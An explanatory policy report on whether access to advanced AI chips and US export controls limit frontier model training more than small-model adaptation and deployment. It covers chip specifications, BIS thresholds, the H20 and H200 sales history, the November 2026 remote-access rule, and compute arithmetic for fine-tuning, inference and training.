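# Do advanced chips limit frontier AI development more than small-model deployment?

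## The chips, the three kinds of AI work, and the three views

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend. Developers of the most capable models link tens of thousands of these chips together. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, measured in operations or numbers of chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China and some other countries. In November 2026, it extended the restrictions to remote access, which is the renting of chips in data centers abroad.

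Analysts disagree about what these restrictions slow. Building a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, takes a great deal of compute, while running a small model on a drone or an office computer takes very little. Serving a large model to millions of people falls somewhere in between. Much of the disagreement arises because writers have different activities in mind.

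### What makes a chip advanced

An accelerator calculates on its logic die, a piece of silicon of at most about 850 square millimeters. The die's computing power depends heavily on the manufacturing process, because a finer process fits more transistors into the same area. Chips made with the newest processes are called leading-edge chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports about 224 million transistors per square millimeter for a current process at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and 113 million for the best mass-production process at SMIC, its Chinese counterpart.

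Arithmetic speed depends partly on this. US export rules measure it by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is 989 times 16, or nearly 16,000.

The arithmetic units are useless without a supply of data. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the logic die and connect to it through thousands of tiny wires. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data crosses that gap. A large model also spreads over many chips, so the links between chips matter as well. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, collected the specifications of the main accelerators, three of which give an idea of the range:

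| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.3 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 3.2 | 540 |

How good a chip is depends on the job, because a chip can be weak on one measure and respectable on another. Huawei's strongest chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of the four-year-old H100 but about the same memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI.

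Very few firms can make advanced chips and their components. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists only three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and TSMC also does the packaging that joins memory to logic. One Dutch company, ASML, makes almost all the machines that print the finest circuits, and export controls keep the advanced ones out of China. A factory with worse machines also throws away more of its output. Blablová and Rahman cite yields of working chips below 50% at SMIC, compared with 90% at TSMC.

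Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips, all American, used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic goes into phones, computers and network equipment. A phone that runs a small model does not compete for high-bandwidth memory, but it does use ordinary memory, whose price also surged in 2026.

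### From training to a model on a desktop

Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It usually takes many linked accelerators weeks or months. The model behind a familiar chatbot was first trained this way on web pages, computer code and images.

Adaptation, or fine-tuning, is further training of an existing model on a modest amount of data for a particular task. A law firm might adapt a general model to draft letters in its house style. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Nvidia researchers, says that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours, so developers can add a new behavior overnight rather than over weeks. A GPU, or graphics processor, is the most common kind of accelerator.

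Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions, such as translating a menu from a phone photo. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases of inference in language models. The model first processes the whole question at once, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. It then writes the answer one fragment at a time, because each fragment depends on the last, and the chip must read the parameters from memory again for each one. Memory bandwidth limits this second phase, and it has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between 2012 and 2022, the bandwidth of Nvidia's chips rose 17-fold, while their arithmetic speed at 64-bit precision rose 80-fold. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that how fast a served model can write depends more on sustained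 bandwidth than on peak arithmetic speed.

Two other techniques make models smaller or cheaper. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one. For example, a shop could have a large model write thousands of replies to customers, then train a small model to imitate them. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, much as a phone saves photos at lower quality to fit more of them in storage.

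Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in October 2026, combines both. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was distilled from Muse Spark, a frontier-class model of Meta's. The language part of Muse Glimmer has about 28 billion parameters, which at two bytes each fill 55.7 gigabytes, too much for any consumer graphics card. Quantization to between four and six bits reduced this to less than 20 gigabytes. Average accuracy on 15 tests fell from 75.7% to 75.6% in the version for 32-gigabyte cards, and to 74.8% in a more compressed version for 24-gigabyte cards. The quantized model runs on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. Muse Glimmer is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters.

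### Three activities, and one word for two of them

Frontier AI developers spend most of their R&D compute budget on work other than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. That work is largely experiments, many of which fail. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) compares the process to a chemist trying one mixture after another. A shortage of chips can therefore hold back a developer that has enough for a final run, because it can run fewer experiments beforehand.

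Serving a large model to millions of users takes a huge number of inferences. Each uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* explains that their total over a model's life often greatly exceeds the training compute. Users also expect a reply within seconds. A frontier model is too big for any single device, so each copy runs on several linked accelerators. Before large language models, inference in data centers usually ran on one chip.

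Adapting and running small models is a separate kind of work. A small model runs on one device or one server card, and the category ranges from vision models with millions of parameters to language models with a few tens of billions. The upper limit changes over time. In 2025 the Nvidia researchers would have set it at about 10 billion, a third of Muse Glimmer's size. Small models often run on edge devices, meaning phones, drones, vehicles or field computers that need no data center. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that the Ukrainian military runs models with only millions of parameters on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200 accelerator.

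Writers on export controls tend to divide AI work into training and "deployment", which then covers both serving large models and running small ones. In *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, for example, Hsu takes deployment to mean the use of AI across factories, logistics networks, government agencies and military units, and argues that trained models can run on less-advanced hardware if it is available in large quantities. This is reasonable for a camera that checks parts on an assembly line, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users depends on that large supply of chips, which Chinese chipmakers can't provide. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

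The slide also happens in the other direction. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that access to H200-level chips would let Chinese labs deploy models at a scale they cannot reach now. That claim is about serving, and it gives no reason to think that a Chinese drone maker is short of chips.

Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher who writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects many military applications to use models in commercial data centers, while others must run on ships, in aircraft and at forward bases where the connection may fail. He also argues that turning a general model into a purpose-built tool requires sustained access to large amounts of compute. That seems to conflict with the few GPU-hours the Nvidia researchers cite, but both can be right, because one fine-tuning run on a small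 model takes far less compute than months of trial and error with larger ones.

### When a constraint binds

A binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if there were more of it, while more of the other inputs would change little. In a bakery with one oven and plenty of flour, the oven is the binding constraint, because more flour would not produce more bread. If the bakery buys a second oven, flour may eventually become the binding constraint.

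Chip production behaves the same way. Packaging limited the supply of AI chips worldwide in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the bottleneck once TSMC had expanded packaging capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei's bottleneck to shift too. High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output in 2026, when Nvidia has 73 times as much of it to use. That gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia will by then get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times, so the weakness of Huawei's individual chips will begin to matter more. Whether chips are the limit therefore depends on the date and on which part of chip production is meant.

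A constraint may make AI work more expensive or slow it down. Blablová and Rahman concluded in 2025 that worse chips and buggy software did not prevent Chinese developers from training and running frontier models, but made it much more expensive. After the November 2026 restrictions, Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the next versions of its models would probably take longer to train, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). He had reason to worry, since an analyst cited in Kok, Yew and Ng's *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) estimates that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms.

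Outright barriers are rarer. The closest is in manufacturing, where SMIC cannot print transistors more densely than a 5-nanometer-class process allows without ASML's advanced machines. That limit will probably last until at least the end of the decade. Huawei plans to work around it by stacking layers of logic from 2030.

Arguments over whether export controls "work" often mix these up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) observes that the controls did not stop the Chinese lab DeepSeek from releasing a high-performing model far more cheaply than its American competitors. This is good evidence that the controls are not a barrier, but much weaker evidence about whether they cause delay, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have released, or when, with more chips.

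### The three views and where they part

One view is that access to advanced chips limits frontier AI development but largely does not limit small models. Gupta and Reddie make the fullest case for this view. They argue that controls on compute harden only a "high-end perimeter", because an adversary can build task-specific weapons systems with specialized data and widely available hardware.

A second view is that chips also limit deployment, because answering users uses scarce accelerators, as training does. Somala therefore criticized US controls in *Ban the H20* for focusing on training hardware and overlooking chips suited to inference.

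The third view is that chips are not the main limit on frontier development or small-model deployment for long. Chatham House points to more efficient algorithms, smuggling and the spread of smaller models. Hsu points to electricity, data centers and the ability of organizations to put AI to use.

These views are more compatible than they seem. Small models may escape chip limits while deployment still needs scarce chips, if the first claim is about drones and the second about chatbots. Gupta and Reddie themselves draw on the third view when they note that Chinese firms trained state-of-the-art models on chips that complied with the export rules. But three disagreements remain once the terms are clear.

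One concerns what a company gives up first when it loses chips. Lau spoke of training. Blablová and Rahman had earlier reported that Tencent and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training, which suggests that inference can move to weaker hardware more easily than training can. But if domestic chips are also scarce, a firm has to choose between serving its paying customers and training its next model, and it is not clear that it would put the model first.

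Another is how far small models depend on frontier models. Muse Glimmer got much of its ability from a far larger teacher model, and an essay in War on the Rocks argues that distillation makes imitation so much cheaper and faster that chip controls alone cannot preserve a lead. Dotterrer estimates that frontier capabilities reach consumer hardware within twelve months. If small models do depend on frontier models, slowing frontier development should eventually slow them too. But restrictions on China do not slow Meta, and anyone in China can download Meta's small model.

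The last disagreement is whether small models can do the work that matters on chips that are easy to obtain. The Nvidia researchers think small models are good enough for most of what AI agents do, which is narrow and repetitive, though they acknowledge the objection that a larger model of the same generation understands language better. The answer largely depends on the task. Gupta and Reddie describe a Chinese-made collection of images for training a model to pick out the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. That is a narrow job for a small vision model, very different from planning an operation or finding an unknown flaw in an adversary's software.

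## What US export controls restrict and what they leave free

The United States restricts exports of AI chips mainly according to their arithmetic speed. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets speed thresholds, and anyone who wants to send a faster chip to China needs a license. The government has rewritten the thresholds once and changed its mind several times about which licenses to grant. Most, but not all, of the hardware that runs small models falls below the thresholds.

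### Measuring a chip

Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, switching to shorter numbers doesn't lower a chip's TPP. An H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

Chipmakers often double the speeds they advertise by assuming that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. BIS does not count this doubling. For example, Nvidia advertises 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its top Jetson Orin module. Without skipping zeros, the figure is 137.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 1,100.

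| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 8.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,800 | 3.3 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 419 | 16 | 6,700 | 1.8 |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,370 | 4.0 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 137.5 | 8 | 1,100 | 0.2 |

The main threshold is a processing performance score of 4,800. Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a license only if it reached that score and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China until the autumn of 2023. Slower links are mainly a problem when thousands of chips train one model together, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

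BIS closed this route in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a license. The rule also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. A data center chip needs a license once it has a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92. If a designer split an H100 into four smaller chips and sold them as a set, each would have a TPP of just under 4,000 but would still need a license, because its density would be about 19, the same as the whole chip's.

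A lower band of chips faces lighter controls. It starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 on a die of 814 square millimeters, which makes its density 2.9. Nvidia surely designed it to fall just short of the band, which it misses by 32 points of TPP on the first condition and 0.3 points of density on the second.

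The density test applies only to chips for data centers. A chip for cars, robots or desktops needs no license under these rules if its TPP is below 4,800. The Jetson Orin is well below that limit, and its successor, the Jetson Thor, is also below it, with a TPP of about 4,100.

The threshold does affect small models that run on gaming cards. The RTX 5090, which runs Meta's Muse Glimmer, is too fast for unrestricted sale to China. Nvidia therefore made a Chinese version with a TPP of about 4,750, and in 2025 it added one with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. A Chinese buyer of the 24-gigabyte card can still run the more compressed version of Muse Glimmer with little loss of accuracy, so the restriction barely limits small models.

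### The gap for memory bandwidth

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster. This made it poor for training but good for inference, where memory bandwidth is often the limit. Nvidia could sell it because none of the export-control tests covered memory bandwidth. The 2022 link test excluded traffic between a chip and its memory, and the 2023 revision dropped that test without replacing it.

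In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). This hurt Huawei, which needs the memory for its own accelerators. But the control applied only to memory sold separately, so a Chinese company could still buy memory that was already packaged with a processor, as in the H20.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a license to export the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. In July, Nvidia announced that the licenses would be granted, and in August it agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then, Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

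The H20 soon mattered less, because President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times its arithmetic speed. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, while the B200 exceeds them. This was the first memory-bandwidth figure for whole chips in the published rules, more than three years after the first controls, and it serves only as a condition for case-by-case review.

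### The H200 trade

The January rule's conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. They also require buyers to screen their own customers so that nobody under sanctions gets remote access. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips traveled through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

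Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 needed Beijing's approval as well as a US license. By July, Washington had licensed a growing group of buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Beijing was slow to give its approval because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It admitted the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

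Sales then picked up for one quarter. In the three months to October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips, or about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. On November 17, interim chief executive Colette Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Her predecessor Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. He has since returned, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, do not expect the old arrangement to resume.

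In early December 2026, the H200 is legal to sell to China with a license, and some Chinese companies have licenses, but Nvidia is not shipping. Beijing kept many H200s out, so the number in China does not reflect the effect of US controls alone.

### From single chips to totals

All these thresholds apply to each chip individually. BIS first tried to limit total chip exports in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere, exempted 18 close allies, and gave most other countries a quota of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

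Small purchases were exempt from the quotas. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. That is a very large amount for a company that adapts small models.

The framework also restricted the export of model weights (a model's trained parameters) for the first time, but only for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS did not restrict open-weight models, so even the most ambitious version of US controls would not have stopped anyone from downloading a small model.

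After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent H100 chips in Malaysia even though they could not import them. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies such as Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, put them in data centers across Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese technology companies. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes ending this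 business as the new rule's main goal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent out compute, but still does not treat the renting itself as an export. Anyone who exports controlled chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through an office in Singapore.

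"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by each chip's TPP gives about 758 H100s or H200s, or 333 B200s. A data center in Norway could therefore install H200s and rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a license, but not 800. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share workloads and data as a unified whole.

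The rule also requires a license if an operator buys chips for one customer, such as a European bank, and later gives a Chinese company access above the limit. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face export restrictions. BIS will decide case by case, so it could approve some applications.

The rule is much stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Exporters now need a license to send any number of advanced chips to any customer there, even a single H100 to a Brazilian university. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, so Microsoft can still equip a data center in Malaysia.

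BIS made another exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows to each user. BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. They are also one of the largest uses of inference at Chinese internet companies. The exception depends on what the chips are used for. An H200 that ranks videos can also run a language model, so an inspector would have to examine the workload to tell which it was doing.

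Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, because the chips never leave the country. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have been smuggled into China, which would be hundreds of thousands of chips.

Enforcement may also depend on who wanted the rule. BIS normally drafts chip rules itself, but it said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Commerce will still decide on licenses.

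### How much fits under the limit

A Chinese company that rented 750 H200s in one foreign data center, just below the limit, would get 18,000 chip-hours a day. The Nvidia researchers say that fine-tuning a small model takes a few chip-hours. If a run took ten chip-hours, the company could do 1,800 runs a day.

Larger models also fit in the memory of 750 H200s, which together have more than 100 terabytes. Adapting a trillion-parameter model by standard methods takes roughly 16 terabytes. A company could therefore train one of the biggest open-weight models further for its own purposes without anyone needing a license.

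Running small models is even easier. A model the size of Muse Glimmer should produce at least 1,000 word fragments per second on one H200 when it answers many users at once. At 500 fragments per reply, 750 chips could generate about 130 million replies a day. Few users of small models need anything close to that capacity, and many don't need a data center.

A large model needs more chips. If each copy takes eight, 750 chips hold about 90 copies. That might be enough for tens of thousands of simultaneous users, which is plenty for a bank or a ministry but not for a national chatbot.

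The limit is tightest for training. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as the H200. On 750 of these chips, that run would take five months, not counting earlier experiments. V3 dates from December 2024 and used little compute even for that time. A run of 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Framework's threshold for restricted weights, would take the same chips more than ten years if they did 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their top speed, a typical rate.

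A company might also rent 750 chips at each of several unlinked sites. This would help a great deal with fine-tuning and small-model inference, which split easily into separate jobs, but would hardly help with a training run, in which chips exchange data constantly. A big chatbot falls in between, because its operator usually wants to shift users between sites, and sharing workloads this way is part of what makes sites linked. How BIS will add up capacity in practice is unsettled, and Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry raise the question in comments on the rule, which are due by January 19, 2027.

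### Which activities the rules were written to stop

US export controls have targeted frontier training from the start. In 2022, BIS used a test of how fast chips can exchange data, which makes sense mainly as a way to stop people from connecting thousands of chips to train one model. The Diffusion Framework set its threshold for controlling model weights by training compute.

BIS came to target the serving of large models more gradually, and its wording is still inconsistent. Its summary of the November rule refers to undermining companies' ability to train advanced models, while the background section refers to "training or running" them and lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. The 12 million TPP limit does restrict a large chatbot service. The older thresholds did too, because any chip fast enough for training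 is also useful for inference. But BIS left the H20 on sale between 2023 and April 2025, which is hard to explain if stopping inference was a priority.

Some of the effects on smaller work, such as those on gaming cards and the Brazilian university, look like side effects. A more important one may be in manufacturing. Since January 2025, factories such as TSMC's have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule leaves Chinese designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This can affect a Chinese company that designs chips for cars or robots, even though BIS was not concerned about cars. Restrictions on chipmaking machines are just as indiscriminate, because SMIC uses its best production lines for both phone processors and AI accelerators.

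These controls otherwise barely restrict adaptation and small-model inference. The chips are too slow and the rented capacity too small to need a license, and anyone can download the weights. Other US rules ban most electronics exports to Russia and restrict sales to Chinese military companies, however slow the chip, so even a Jetson module can't legally be sold to everyone. But those rules only work if the seller knows who the buyer is, which is harder when the modules are mass-market products that cost between a few hundred and about two thousand dollars.

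## The case that chips limit the frontier and small models escape

Frontier models tend to be more capable when they are trained with more compute. Adapting an existing small model takes perhaps a hundred-millionth as much compute as training a frontier model, and the result can run on chips that the United States does not restrict. A developer can therefore keep adapting and deploying small models without restricted chips.

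### Compute at the frontier and below it

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how much of the difference between language models comes from compute. They gathered the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to separate the effect of compute from the effects of the developer and the release date, which captures methods that all developers share. They estimate that ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

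Compute explains only about a third of the differences in scores across all 809 models, but 80–90% of performance for the best models. Improvements in shared methods over the period had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, while the compute used for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

The figure for the best models is less certain than it looks because companies such as OpenAI rarely disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI infers compute for several closed models from their benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. If a regression of benchmark scores on compute uses estimates like these, the result partly reflects the relationship assumed in making them. Still, errors of that size are small compared with a 5,000-fold increase.

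The compute needed to stay at the frontier also keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer that matched the frontier and then bought no chips for two years would have about a twenty-fifth of the compute it needed. Barath Harithas made a similar point in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He thought that China could match the largest American training runs of the time, on about 100,000 chips, if it concentrated its chips in one place. But the number of chips needed is growing, from about 25,000 for GPT-4 in 2023 to perhaps millions for a frontier model in 2030. By then, he argued, a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips would not be enough.

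Below the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed score fell 50-fold over the period. The score was low, at 15% after correction for guessing, and some of the saving may come from larger teacher models, whose own training compute the calculation leaves out. Even so, a given stock of chips provides a smaller share of the compute needed for a frontier model each year, while it can train more models at any fixed level below the frontier.

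### Eleven hours on one chip

The compute of a training run, measured in operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to change it takes about four more operations.

Suppose an insurance company adapts an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, about as much text as 800 novels. That takes 6 × 8 billion × 100 million operations, or 4.8 × 10^18. The largest training run with a published estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and at the usual rate of growth the largest runs of 2026 would be several times bigger.

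| Job | Operations | Time on one chip at 120 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^18 | 11 hours |
| Training Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from scratch | 7.2 × 10^23 | 190 years |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 130,000 years |

A chip that sustains 120 trillion operations per second is ordinary. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, reaches that rate at 38% of its top speed, and Huawei's Ascend 910B, from 2022, at 32%. A chip just under the US threshold of 4,800 TPP has a top speed of nearly 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 40% of that is also about 120 trillion. Nvidia's gaming card for China is in this range, although gaming cards run at half speed when they add up results as precisely as most training requires. The insurer's job might take a day on a gaming card.

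Training Grok 4 would have required about 146,000 H100s for 100 days, assuming they ran at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, which says frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

The insurer's first attempt probably won't work well enough. But even 200 attempts would use only a 500,000th of the compute used to train Grok 4, and ten chips could run them all in nine days. Failed experiments, which are a serious expense for a frontier developer, are therefore a minor one for the insurer.

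Training the small model, Llama 3, from scratch would have taken a thousand of these chips about 70 days. Many companies could manage that, but not with an office computer. The insurer doesn't have to train the model itself only because Meta has already done so and lets others download it.

### Fitting the job into memory

Ordinary training requires storing 16 bytes for every parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its latest calculated change, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that steady the changes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that adds up to 128 gigabytes. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a hardware guide from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

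Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gets around this by freezing the original parameters and training a small correction to them. A typical block of parameters in a model of this size is a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, and multiplies them to produce a correction for every number in the block. Together, the thin tables contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the block. This allows only fairly simple corrections, but they are usually enough to teach a model a format, a vocabulary or a narrow task.

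With LoRA, only the thin tables need the extra bytes. The tables and their extra bytes take about 1 gigabyte for the whole model, and the frozen parameters take another 16, or 4 if the developer quantizes them to 4 bits. Intermediate results add several gigabytes, but fine-tuning still fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. LoRA also saves up to a third of the arithmetic, because the chip no longer calculates changes to the frozen parameters. The finished correction is about 125 megabytes, small enough to send to a ship or a remote clinic over a poor connection.

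### Running the finished model

A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a gaming card or a good laptop. A trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so just holding it in memory requires 13 H100s, or eight H200s with 141 gigabytes each.

Because a chip reads the active parameters again for every token, its speed for one user can't exceed its memory bandwidth divided by the size of those parameters. For the 10-gigabyte model, the limits are:

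| Chip | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 200 | 20 |
| Nvidia A100 | 1,500 | 150 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 1,800 | 180 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,300 | 330 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,000 | 800 |

Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip also has to read its stored record of the conversation. But 20 tokens per second is about 15 words per second, several times faster than most people read, so a single user would hardly notice the difference between the A100 and the B200.

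Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion of them reads 32 gigabytes per token at 8 bits per parameter, and the bandwidth of one H200 would allow 150 tokens per second. The operator still has to keep all 1,000 gigabytes in fast memory because the next token may need different parameters, so this technique makes large models faster but doesn't make them fit on small devices.

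Older accelerators are also easier to find than new ones. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip did. The chips stay in wide use after that, and many are more than powerful enough for a small model.

### Why weak chips in large numbers are a poor substitute

If one A100 is good enough for adaptation, a country might hope to train a frontier model on enough chips of that kind. Nvidia's Jensen Huang suggested this in an interview, calling AI "a parallel computing problem" and asking why China couldn't use four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* is a reply to him.

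This is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging data. In each step of a training run, every chip processes its own share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips combine their results before starting the next step. Chips that share one copy of a large model also exchange intermediate results within each step.

Suppose each step takes one second of calculation, and then every chip must exchange 90 gigabytes. The exchange takes a tenth of a second over Nvidia's links, which carry 900 gigabytes per second. Over an ordinary PCIe 4.0 connection, at 64 gigabytes per second, it takes 1.4 seconds, so the chips spend more than half their time waiting. Quadrupling the number of chips connected by PCIe cuts the calculation to a quarter of a second but barely shortens the exchange, so the run becomes less than one and a half times as fast. Engineers can hide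 some of the waiting by calculating and exchanging at the same time, but the problem gets worse as the number of chips grows.

Huawei has developed faster links to deal with this. Blablová and Rahman put them at less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's in 2025.

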